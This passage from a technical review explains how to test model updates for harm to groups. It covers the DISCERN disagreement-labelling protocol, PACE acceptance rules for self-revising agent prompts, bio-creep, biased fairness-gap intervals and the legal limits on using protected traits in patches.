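An operator who could tell which cases were likely to flip could send them to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs available when the model makes its prediction, including the new model's confidence and measures of how much the two versions' probabilities or internal representations differ. In August 2026 they reported that no sign was best for every task or update. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while differences between the versions' probabilities helped more often with programming and harder maths.

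Confidence is also much less useful in deployment than in tests with labels. Sheng and Lu scored each sign by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen case that didn't flip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among questions that the old model had got right. Among all questions it scored only 0.59 to 0.63, because the new model is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong, which an operator without labels can't exclude.

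### Finding no harm is not evidence of safety

A common way to test an update is to release it unless some group has become significantly worse. Updates pass this test most easily when the operator has little data. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an update lowers a group's score by 20 points, the operator tolerates a loss of 5, and the estimate has a standard error of 10. The operator would release the update 56% of the time, because the data usually can't rule out a loss within the tolerance. If the operator instead required the data to rule out a loss greater than 5 points, the update would be released less than 0.1% of the time.

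The weaker rule, which blocks an update only if a test finds significant harm, can miss more harm as the number of groups grows. Operators who run many tests usually require stronger evidence from each one to avoid false alarms, which makes real harm harder to detect. In a simulation with 32 groups of 512 cases each, one group got worse by slightly more than the tolerance. The weaker rule allowed the update in 99.7% of trials, while the rule that requires evidence of safety for every group allowed it in 2.6%.

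The stricter rule needs no correction for the number of groups. If an update harms a group, the operator can release it only if that group's test wrongly passes it, which has at most a 5% chance of happening however many other groups there are. But a safe update also has to pass every test, so it becomes harder to approve as the number of groups grows. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a public dataset of digits, it kept the old model in every run because there was too little data to show that any update was safe.

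### Labelling only the disagreements

Labels are often the most expensive part of such a test. *Pay Only for Disagreement*, published in September 2026, presents DISCERN, a protocol that reduces the number of labels needed. If the loss depends only on the prediction and the true label, as the error rate does, the two models have the same loss whenever they make the same prediction, whatever the label is. So any difference in their error rates comes from cases where they disagree. If they disagree on a share ρ of cases, their error rates can differ by at most ρ.

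Let ε be the largest rise in error that the operator will accept. The protocol works as follows:

1. Run both models on incoming cases and count how often they disagree. This takes no labels.
2. Keep an upper confidence limit on ρ. If it falls below ε, certify the update.
3. Otherwise, pick some of the disagreements at random and obtain their labels. Give each labelled case a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, so that the estimate remains unbiased.
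4. Use these cases to keep a confidence interval for the change in error. Certify the update if the whole interval is below ε, raise an alarm if the whole interval is above zero, and otherwise continue.

The intervals stay valid no matter how often the operator checks them or when it stops. A second model can help choose which disagreements to label, and even a very bad choice wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the intervals. However, the choice must not depend on the true label. For example, if the operator sends cases for labelling because users complained about the outcome, the estimate is biased and the guarantee no longer holds.

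To see why this saves labels, suppose the models disagree on 5% of cases and ε is 1%. A rise of one point in overall error means that the new model loses 20% more of the disagreements than it wins. Detecting an imbalance of size ε/ρ takes on the order of (ρ/ε)² labels. If the operator labels cases at random, most of them are agreements, which contain no information about the difference, so the number rises to the order of ρ/ε². The paper also proves that no method can do better than these rates, apart from constants and logarithms. The table shows both expressions for ε = 1%, ignoring those factors:

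| Disagreement rate ρ | Labelling only disagreements, ρ²/ε² | Labelling at random, ρ/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 200 |
| 5% | 25 | 500 |
| 30% | 900 | 3,000 |

The experiments used 715 pairs of simple classifiers and 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. With ε at 1%, 56% of the tests on harmless classifier updates ended in a certificate without any labels. In the 163 tests where the models disagreed on more than about 1% of cases, DISCERN needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. It raised an alarm in 651 of 660 tests of updates that increased error by at least two points, and never for a harmless update.

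These label counts are far above the figures in the table because the intervals are cautious. They grew in proportion to ρ instead of ρ² because a lower-order term in the formula dominated at this tolerance. The protocol still needed about a seventh to a ninth as many labels as random labelling.

A high share of certificates needed no labels also because most of the harmless updates in the experiments were small changes, such as storing the model's numbers with less precision, which typically altered fewer than one prediction in a thousand. A new generation of a language model changes far more. Counting only the flips in Sheng and Lu's data, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 disagreed on at least 26% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Certifying such an update always requires labels, and labelling only the disagreements reduces the number needed by a factor of at most about four.

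#### Separate verdicts for groups

An update can pass the overall test and still harm a group, so the operator can run the protocol separately for each slice of traffic, such as a region or a language. With K slices, each test gets 1/K of the allowed error probability, which makes all the verdicts valid together. The slices may overlap because the proof only adds up error probabilities. In a trial with eight slices, the protocol raised three false alarms and detected 89% of the slices that the researcher had deliberately made worse.

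Small groups still take a long time to test. Even in a single test at a fixed time, showing with 95% confidence that the models disagree on less than 1% of a group requires about 300 members with no disagreements. If the group makes up 1% of traffic, that takes about 30,000 cases. The operator also has to name the groups in advance, because the protocol doesn't search for unknown ones.

#### Losses that the protocol excludes

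The main guarantee doesn't apply to losses that depend on more than the final prediction. Calibration is one example, because two models can both predict "yes" while giving different probabilities. For losses that change smoothly with the model's score, the paper replaces the disagreement rate with the average difference between the two models' scores. The paper gives no guarantee for open-ended text that a person or another model has to judge.

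The protocol also assumes the population stays the same during the test. When the researcher simulated sudden shifts, the 95% intervals missed the true change at some point in 15.9% of runs. Restarting the interval every 2,000 cases reduced the miss rate to 6.5%, counted per 2,000-case period instead of per run.

### Agents that revise themselves

Some AI agents rewrite their own prompts and keep a change if it raises their score on a small set of test problems. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for accepting such changes. Like DISCERN, it compares the old and new versions on the same problems and counts only those that exactly one version gets right.

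The test works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. The stake grows by 50% each time only the new version is right and shrinks by 50% each time only the old version is right. The agent adopts the change once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

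ZayxShawn tried this with small language models on school maths problems, reusing the same 40 problems to test each change. When one real improvement was hidden among useless changes, the usual rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30–42% of these did not improve accuracy on new problems. PACE accepted only the real improvement. When no large improvement was available, the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost about five percentage points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did almost as well, so most of the benefit probably came from requiring real evidence before accepting a change.

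PACE's guarantee covers one decision at a time, so an agent that tries 200 useless changes could accept up to ten on average. The guarantee also doesn't account for holdout reuse, where later proposals depend on earlier results from the same problems. DISCERN handles a sequence of updates by giving the k-th update a share of the allowed error probability proportional to 1/k². These shares have a finite total, so the operator can keep the chance of ever issuing a false certificate below 5%, however many updates there are.

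PACE also looks only at overall accuracy, so an agent can adopt a change that makes one kind of problem worse.

### Losing a little with every update

A model can get steadily worse even if every test gives the right answer. Suppose the first version has 20% error, and the operator compares each update only with the version before it and accepts any that raises error by less than one percentage point. Ten updates can then raise error to almost 30%. *Pay Only for Disagreement* describes its guarantee for sequences as control of this gradual decline, called bio-creep. But the guarantee prevents only false certificates, and error can rise this much even when all ten certificates are true.

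PACE avoids this problem by requiring each new version to be better than the last, so it also rejects a cheaper model that is equally accurate. An operator who wants to accept such models can compare each one with the best earlier version, as MonotoneFalsifyAndUpdate does for identified groups.

This increases the number of labels needed, because models several versions apart disagree more often. If each update changes 3% of predictions, the tenth version may differ from the original on up to 30%. The number of labels grows with the square of the disagreement rate, ρ², so certifying the tenth version against the original could take up to 100 times as many labels as certifying it against the ninth.

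Researchers have studied this decline mainly in medical software, which companies can update much more easily than a drug or a physical device. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated several rules that a regulator might use to approve updates automatically. Bio-creep occurred regularly under rules that did not control the rate of mistaken approvals. Two rules that controlled that rate limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

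Besides the tolerance, mistaken approvals also cause decline, because every test has some chance of passing a harmful update. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier rules control these mistakes only if the patient population stays the same, and it develops rules for populations that change.

In China, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a medical device company that retrains its model on new data needs a new review only if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. Comparing with the registered version is safer than comparing with the previous update, because small losses can't build up unnoticed between registrations. But under this rule, the lack of a significant difference counts as evidence that the change is minor,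 so a company with a small test set is less likely to need a review.

### Measuring changes in the gap between groups

Operators sometimes want to show that an update made a model fairer because it narrowed the gap between two groups' error rates. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) found that the usual confidence intervals for the change in this gap can be unreliable.

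A simulation covered 2,000 audits of models that developers had updated over ten periods, with 1,250 people in each period. Resampling the same data gave two kinds of 95% interval, which had the same width and differed only in their position around the estimate.

| Result for the gap in true positive rates | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change | 92.20% | 84.55% |
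| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| No conclusion | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic interval led to more correct conclusions but also many more errors. In 13 audits it wrongly indicated that the gap had narrowed by more than half a percentage point. An operator who chose the method that reached a conclusion most often would have chosen the less reliable one.

The difficulty comes partly from ignoring the direction of the gap. If two groups have exactly the same rate, random variation will still produce some difference in a sample, so the estimated size of the gap is too large on average. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, the old model has no gap and the new one has a gap of five points. With 500 people with the relevant outcome in one group and 2,000 in the other, the estimated increase averages about three points. Averaging over ten periods narrows the interval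 but doesn't correct this error. Here, the percentile interval contained the true increase in 12% of audits, although it never indicated a decrease.

The gap between two groups can also narrow when updating a model makes it worse for one of them. In census data from 29 states, updating an employment model narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points. Over the same period, the false positive rate for Black people was 0.56 points higher than it would have been without updates. With the records weighted to represent the population, the same updates widened the gap by 0.53 points.

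To check that no group got worse, the operator can avoid this bias by testing the change in each group's error separately. Each estimated change keeps its sign, so random overestimates and underestimates cancel on average.

### Patching a language model

In principle, a patch list can be added to a language model. For example, the group function g could be a classifier that recognises medical questions, and h could be a version of the model fine-tuned on medicine. The proof that a patch lowers overall loss still applies, as long as each answer gets a score. But the main trials of patch lists used census tables, and experiments with language models have tested only parts of the idea.

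Developers usually make such a change by training the model itself, and the effects spread beyond the intended cases. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to behave differently on a declared set of requests, such as medical questions or cases covered by a new policy. They compared the old and new versions on more than 34,000 questions, mostly multiple choice, from eleven subjects. With LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the model, only about 7–36% of the changed answers were to requests in the declared set.

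Overall accuracy often hid these side effects. One medical update raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points, but it changed 9.9% of the answers there. About 4.4% of all answers outside medicine went from wrong to right, and 3.3% went from right to wrong.

DISCERN's label-free certificate doesn't work for updates like these, because a useful update is supposed to change many answers. Usama and Qadir instead measure disagreement only outside the declared set. The set has to be fixed before training by the developer, who could otherwise define it afterwards to include every change. The test needs no labels, but it also counts improvements outside the set as unwanted changes.

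Training the new model to also reproduce the old model's answers on other, unlabelled questions cut the unwanted changes to between a third and a seventh of their previous level for most of the LoRA updates. A few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled questions were then enough to certify that at most 5% of answers outside the set had changed. However, one of the two main models lost part of its small improvement in medicine.

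A patch would avoid the spread without this extra training. The operator would send medical questions to the new version and everything else to the old one. With LoRA, storing both versions takes little extra space because they share most of their parameters. The result would then depend on how well the classifier recognises medical questions.

Sheng and Lu tried something close to a repair, using the old model for the 10% of requests with the highest estimated risk of a flip. Among the three published cases, the only clear gain in overall accuracy was 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. They also chose the warning sign after seeing the results. In another case, the old model corrected 27% of the negative flips, but overall accuracy fell by 0.3 points because it also gave wrong answers to some requests that the new model had got right. An operator who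 treated the rerouted requests as a proposed group and checked the gain on held-out data would have rejected that change.

Testing is harder for open-ended text. Usama and Qadir found that processing an unchanged model's requests in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of its chat responses, so none of their updates could pass the test on chat. An operator could still patch a chat model by using a judge's scores as the loss, but the guarantee would then apply to those scores. Labelling only the answers that differ would save little work, because two versions of a model rarely write exactly the same answer.

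## Which people and which kinds of error the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits each identified group's loss under a patched model to at most ε/μ(g) above that group's lowest loss under any earlier version. A model can meet this guarantee and still harm people, because the guarantee covers only the population the holdout data were drawn from, the groups someone has identified, and one measure of average loss.

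### People missing from the data

Patching can correct errors only on the population that the data came from. Globus-Harris and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method. A model may seem to work well for a group only because the operator failed to collect data on representative members of that group.

Sometimes the data include the right kinds of people but too few of them. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a hospital's patients but only 2% of its holdout cases. A patch that lowers the group's error by 30 percentage points has a true gain of 0.03 but a measured gain of 0.006, so an operator with a tolerance of 0.02 rejects it. Giving the group's cases five times their usual weight corrects the measured gain, although the estimate still depends on few people. Weighting doesn't help if the sampled members differ from the rest of the group, for example if the only rural patients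 sampled were well enough to travel to a city clinic. The operator then has to collect cases from the patients who stayed at home.

The operator's decisions can also keep people out of the data. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, so its holdout set contains nobody it refused, and it can't test a patch that would approve more members of a group. Blum and Lykouris prove that a lender with this one-sided feedback can still do nearly as well on every group as the rule proposed for that group. Each of their three methods has a drawback, such as computing time that grows exponentially with the number of groups or an error bound that may be too loose to help small groups.

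A simple remedy is to approve a random 2% of the applicants the patched model would refuse and count each of them 50 times in the holdout set. Some of these loans will end in default, and in medicine giving treatment at random may be unethical.

### Changes after deployment

A holdout set that was representative last year may not be representative now. Suppose half of a group is under 40. The old model errs on 20% of members at any age, while the patch errs on 5% of the younger members and 25% of the older ones. The patch lowers the group's error from 20% to 15%. If the older members later make up 80% of the group, its error under the patch rises to 21%, which is higher than the old model's 20%.

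*Emerging algorithmic bias* covers 1.7 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. The researchers trained models on 2013 data to predict death, pneumonia and readmission within 30 days of surgery, then measured gaps by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The gaps shifted both in the original models and in models they kept updating to maintain overall performance. Updating sometimes reversed a shift and sometimes widened the gap. A wider gap doesn't prove that predictions got worse for the disadvantaged group, since they may have improved more for the other one.

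The operator of a patched model can collect recent labelled cases, repeat the repair check for every identified group, and use an earlier version of the model for any group whose patch has become harmful. The count toward the maximum number of patches then restarts, because the proof of that maximum assumes a fixed population.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the US consumer finance regulator, requires lenders to revalidate their credit scoring systems often enough to keep them statistically sound. The revalidation clause sets no interval and doesn't mention separate checks for groups.

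### Unreliable labels

The operator measures error against the recorded label, which may be wrong. If a random 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong, with mistakes equally likely for everyone, the expected measured gain is 80% of the true gain. Some good patches will then fall below the threshold, but the mistakes don't make harmful patches look helpful.

Mistakes in the records are more dangerous when they are concentrated in one group. Suppose 30 of a group's 100 members are ill, but doctors have diagnosed only 20 of them. One model flags all 30, and another flags only the 20 with a diagnosis. Measured against the records, the first model has 10% error and the second has none. Replacing the first with the second would count as a ten-point improvement, even though the second misses ten people who are ill.

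More patching can't reveal this problem, because every check uses the same labels. The operator can ask experts to re-examine a random sample of cases, or run an independent test on them, and use that sample with its corrected labels as the holdout set. The training labels can stay imperfect, since the checks depend only on the holdout labels.

### Missing features

No patch can help a group if the data lack the information needed to predict its outcomes. If a group's error stays high after a serious search for a patch, that suggests this problem, but the operator still has to work out what kind of data is missing. The operator can train one model on half of the group's records and another on all of them. If the second model has lower error, more records of the same kind will probably help. If the two errors are about the same, the operator can record extra features for a few hundred members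 and see whether a model that uses them does better. If neither step helps, the outcomes may be largely unpredictable.

A patch that uses a new feature is also harder to check, because the existing holdout cases don't include it. A proposer could supply new cases, but might pick favourable ones. Globus-Harris and colleagues leave open how to verify such proposals. The operator can record the feature for a new random sample of the population, but has to pay for this before knowing whether the patch works.

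### Groups that nobody has identified

A group has no protection until the operator accepts a patch for it, so Native residents of Oregon could lose accuracy in the 2022 census experiment before a patch for them was accepted. An operator can protect known groups sooner by including them in the repair checks from the start. The proof doesn't require a group to have its own patch, and the added checks need little extra data.

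Protecting women and Black people separately doesn't protect Black women. Here is an example with 100 people in each row:

| Group | Errors before the update | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 20 | 35 |
| White women | 20 | 5 |
| Black men | 20 | 5 |
| White men | 20 | 20 |

Total errors fall from 80 to 65. The model still makes 40 errors on women and 40 on Black people, so neither group needs a repair, but the error rate for Black women has risen from 20% to 35%. The operator would notice this only by checking Black women separately, which requires enough of them in the holdout set.

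### When the law restricts the group test

Testing for group membership at prediction time can be unlawful if a protected trait such as race defines the group. But group membership sometimes carries useful information, as *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out, and leaving the trait out can lose it.

Under the CFPB rule, age is the only protected trait that a credit scoring system may use, and it must not count against elderly applicants. The other protected traits include race, religion, national origin, sex and marital status, so a US lender can't patch its scoring model with a test for any of these. The rule also prohibits lenders from using neutral criteria, such as postcodes, as proxies to intentionally favour or disadvantage people by a protected trait. That wording could cover a patch meant to help a group. A patch for a group found by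 searching for errors, such as self-employed applicants, is less likely to cause difficulty.

The rule, effective July 2026, also ended liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for neutral practices that have unequal effects. In October, two organisations sued to overturn this change and two others, according to a press release from a law centre representing them, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such suit. None of the three changes concerns the ban on protected traits in scoring, so the ban would probably remain even if the plaintiffs won.

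The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is more permissive, letting developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends.

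These conditions suit an internal audit better than a patch. A patch that tests for ethnic origin needs that information for every new person, so the operator would probably need another legal basis for using the information. A public bounty that gave participants real records of ethnic origin would break the condition on other parties. The permission does not require anyone to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category. The main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, do not begin until December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

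The answer can also differ between traits. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) notes that US law applies different levels of scrutiny to methods that use race, gender or sexual orientation.

#### Guessing who belongs to a group

An operator who doesn't have the trait on record could try to infer it. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) warns against using inferred traits to make decisions about individuals. Inferring a trait gives people a sensitive label that they never provided and that is sometimes wrong, and the law may forbid the inference even when it is accurate. The paper accepts inferring traits when an operator is auditing its own system. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) studies how to use proxies to adjust scores when group data is missing.

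With list-shaped patches, a proxy also changes whom the guarantee covers. Suppose a proxy for group B selects 100 people, 80 of whom belong to B. A patch raises the errors among those 80 from 15 to 18 and lowers the errors among the other 20 from 15 to 2. B is worse off, but the patch passes because the proxy group's error falls from 30% to 20%.

If the operator can lawfully use the trait for testing but not for prediction, it can reject any patch that harms the group on the holdout set. This protects the group without requiring the deployed model to test for membership, but everyone else loses the benefit of the rejected patch. The CFPB rule mentions self-tests as a permitted use of information that lenders otherwise can't consider. A lawyer would need to determine whether a lender may choose between models based on such a test.

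### Misses and false alarms

The guarantee applies to one average loss, so a patch can lower a group's error rate while making the more serious kind of error much more common. Suppose a model predicts which patients will develop a complication, and 20 of the 100 patients in one group will develop it.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Complications missed | 4 | 12 |
| False alarms | 16 | 2 |
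| Error rate | 20% | 14% |
| Miss rate among the 20 | 20% | 60% |
| False alarm rate among the other 80 | 20% | 2.5% |

When the loss is the error rate, the new model improves the group's result by six points but misses three times as many complications.

The operator can prevent this by assigning a higher loss to misses than to false alarms. If a miss has a loss of 5 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the old model's total loss is 4 × 5 + 16 = 36 and the new model's is 12 × 5 + 2 = 62, so the operator rejects the patch. The proofs work for any such loss, but the holdout bound requires losses between 0 and 1, so the operator should divide these losses by 5. The group's average loss is then 0.072 with the old model and 0.124 with the new one.

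The operator has to decide in advance how many false alarms a miss counts for. The new model is better if that number is below 1.75 and the old one if it is above, so someone who chose the number after seeing the results could approve either model. Someone who kept changing it could switch between the two models forever and count every switch as an improvement, and the proof that patching eventually stops would no longer apply.

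Even with fixed costs, a patch can increase the number of misses. A model with 5 misses and 10 false alarms has a total cost of 35, slightly less than the old model. If no rise in misses is acceptable, the operator has to test the miss rate separately and reject some patches that would lower the total cost. Using misses alone as the loss doesn't work, because a model could reach zero loss by flagging everyone.

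#### Why averaging the two rates fails

Blum and Lykouris prove that it can be impossible to serve overlapping groups well when each group's loss is the average of its miss rate and false alarm rate. In a version of their example, groups A and B have 100 members each and share 20 of them. All 80 people who are only in A have the outcome, and none of the 80 who are only in B do. Of the 20 people in both groups, ten have the outcome, and no feature shows which ten.

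A's preferred model predicts "no" for the shared 20. It misses 10 of A's 90 positive cases and raises no false alarms, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate average 5.6% on A. B's preferred model predicts "yes" for the same people and also averages 5.6% on its own group. But if the model predicts "no" for everyone in the shared 20, it misses all ten of B's positive cases, and B's average rises to 50%. If it predicts "yes" for all of them, A's average is 50%. If it chooses between the two predictions at random, at least one group's average is always 25% or more.

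The conflict arises because A has 10 negative cases and 90 positive ones, so a false alarm counts nine times as much as a miss. In B the ratio is reversed. With a cost-weighted loss, each kind of mistake has the same weight in every group. If a miss has weight 5 and a false alarm has weight 1, predicting "yes" for the shared 20 gives the lower loss in both groups.

Blum and Lykouris mainly study people who arrive one at a time, but this result also holds for a model trained once on a fixed dataset. It holds for any other fixed weighting that counts both rates, too. The result rules out a general guarantee for balanced accuracy, a common performance measure that equals one minus the average of the two rates.

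### Should operators accept unequal error?

Patching can leave gaps in error between groups, and it can widen a gap if the first good patch is for the group that the model already served better. The main argument for accepting a gap is that once a model is Bayes-optimal, the only way to equalise unequal errors is to raise one group's error.

The opposing argument is that the lowest achievable error depends on which features and labels the institution chose to collect. If those choices suited the majority, a "best possible" model can preserve other groups' disadvantage. People in the group with the higher error still face more wrong decisions, even if nobody could have done better with the available records. Equal-error rules can also improve true accuracy when bias has corrupted the training data, according to earlier research that Globus-Harris and colleagues cite.

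In medicine, error that differs between groups can conflict with the usual fairness standard. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* reports that fairness in clinical prediction most often means equal sensitivity, and therefore equal miss rates, across groups. It calls the choice of measure a policy decision because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening.

In *Diversified Ensembling*, Globus-Harris and colleagues accept that equal-error rules may suit some cases, but suggest that a large difference between groups in the best achievable error may be a reason to collect more data or better features. Doing so is better than deliberately worsening predictions for patients or borrowers who want accurate ones. But it helps the disadvantaged group only if the operator collects the data, so an operator who accepts a gap should publish each group's error and a plan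 for reducing it.

### Questions to ask about an update

Anyone who claims that an update harmed no group should be able to answer these questions:

- Which groups did you check, including overlaps such as Black women, and did you choose them before seeing the results?
- Did you compare each group's error with its lowest under any earlier version, or only with the previous version?
- How many labelled members of each group did you have, and how large an increase in error could the test have missed?
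- When did you collect the cases, and who is missing from them?
- Who or what produced the labels, and are they equally reliable for every group?
- What happened to misses and false alarms separately in each group?
- How many other updates did you test on the same cases?
- If protecting a group requires the deployed model to test for membership, can it do so accurately and lawfully?
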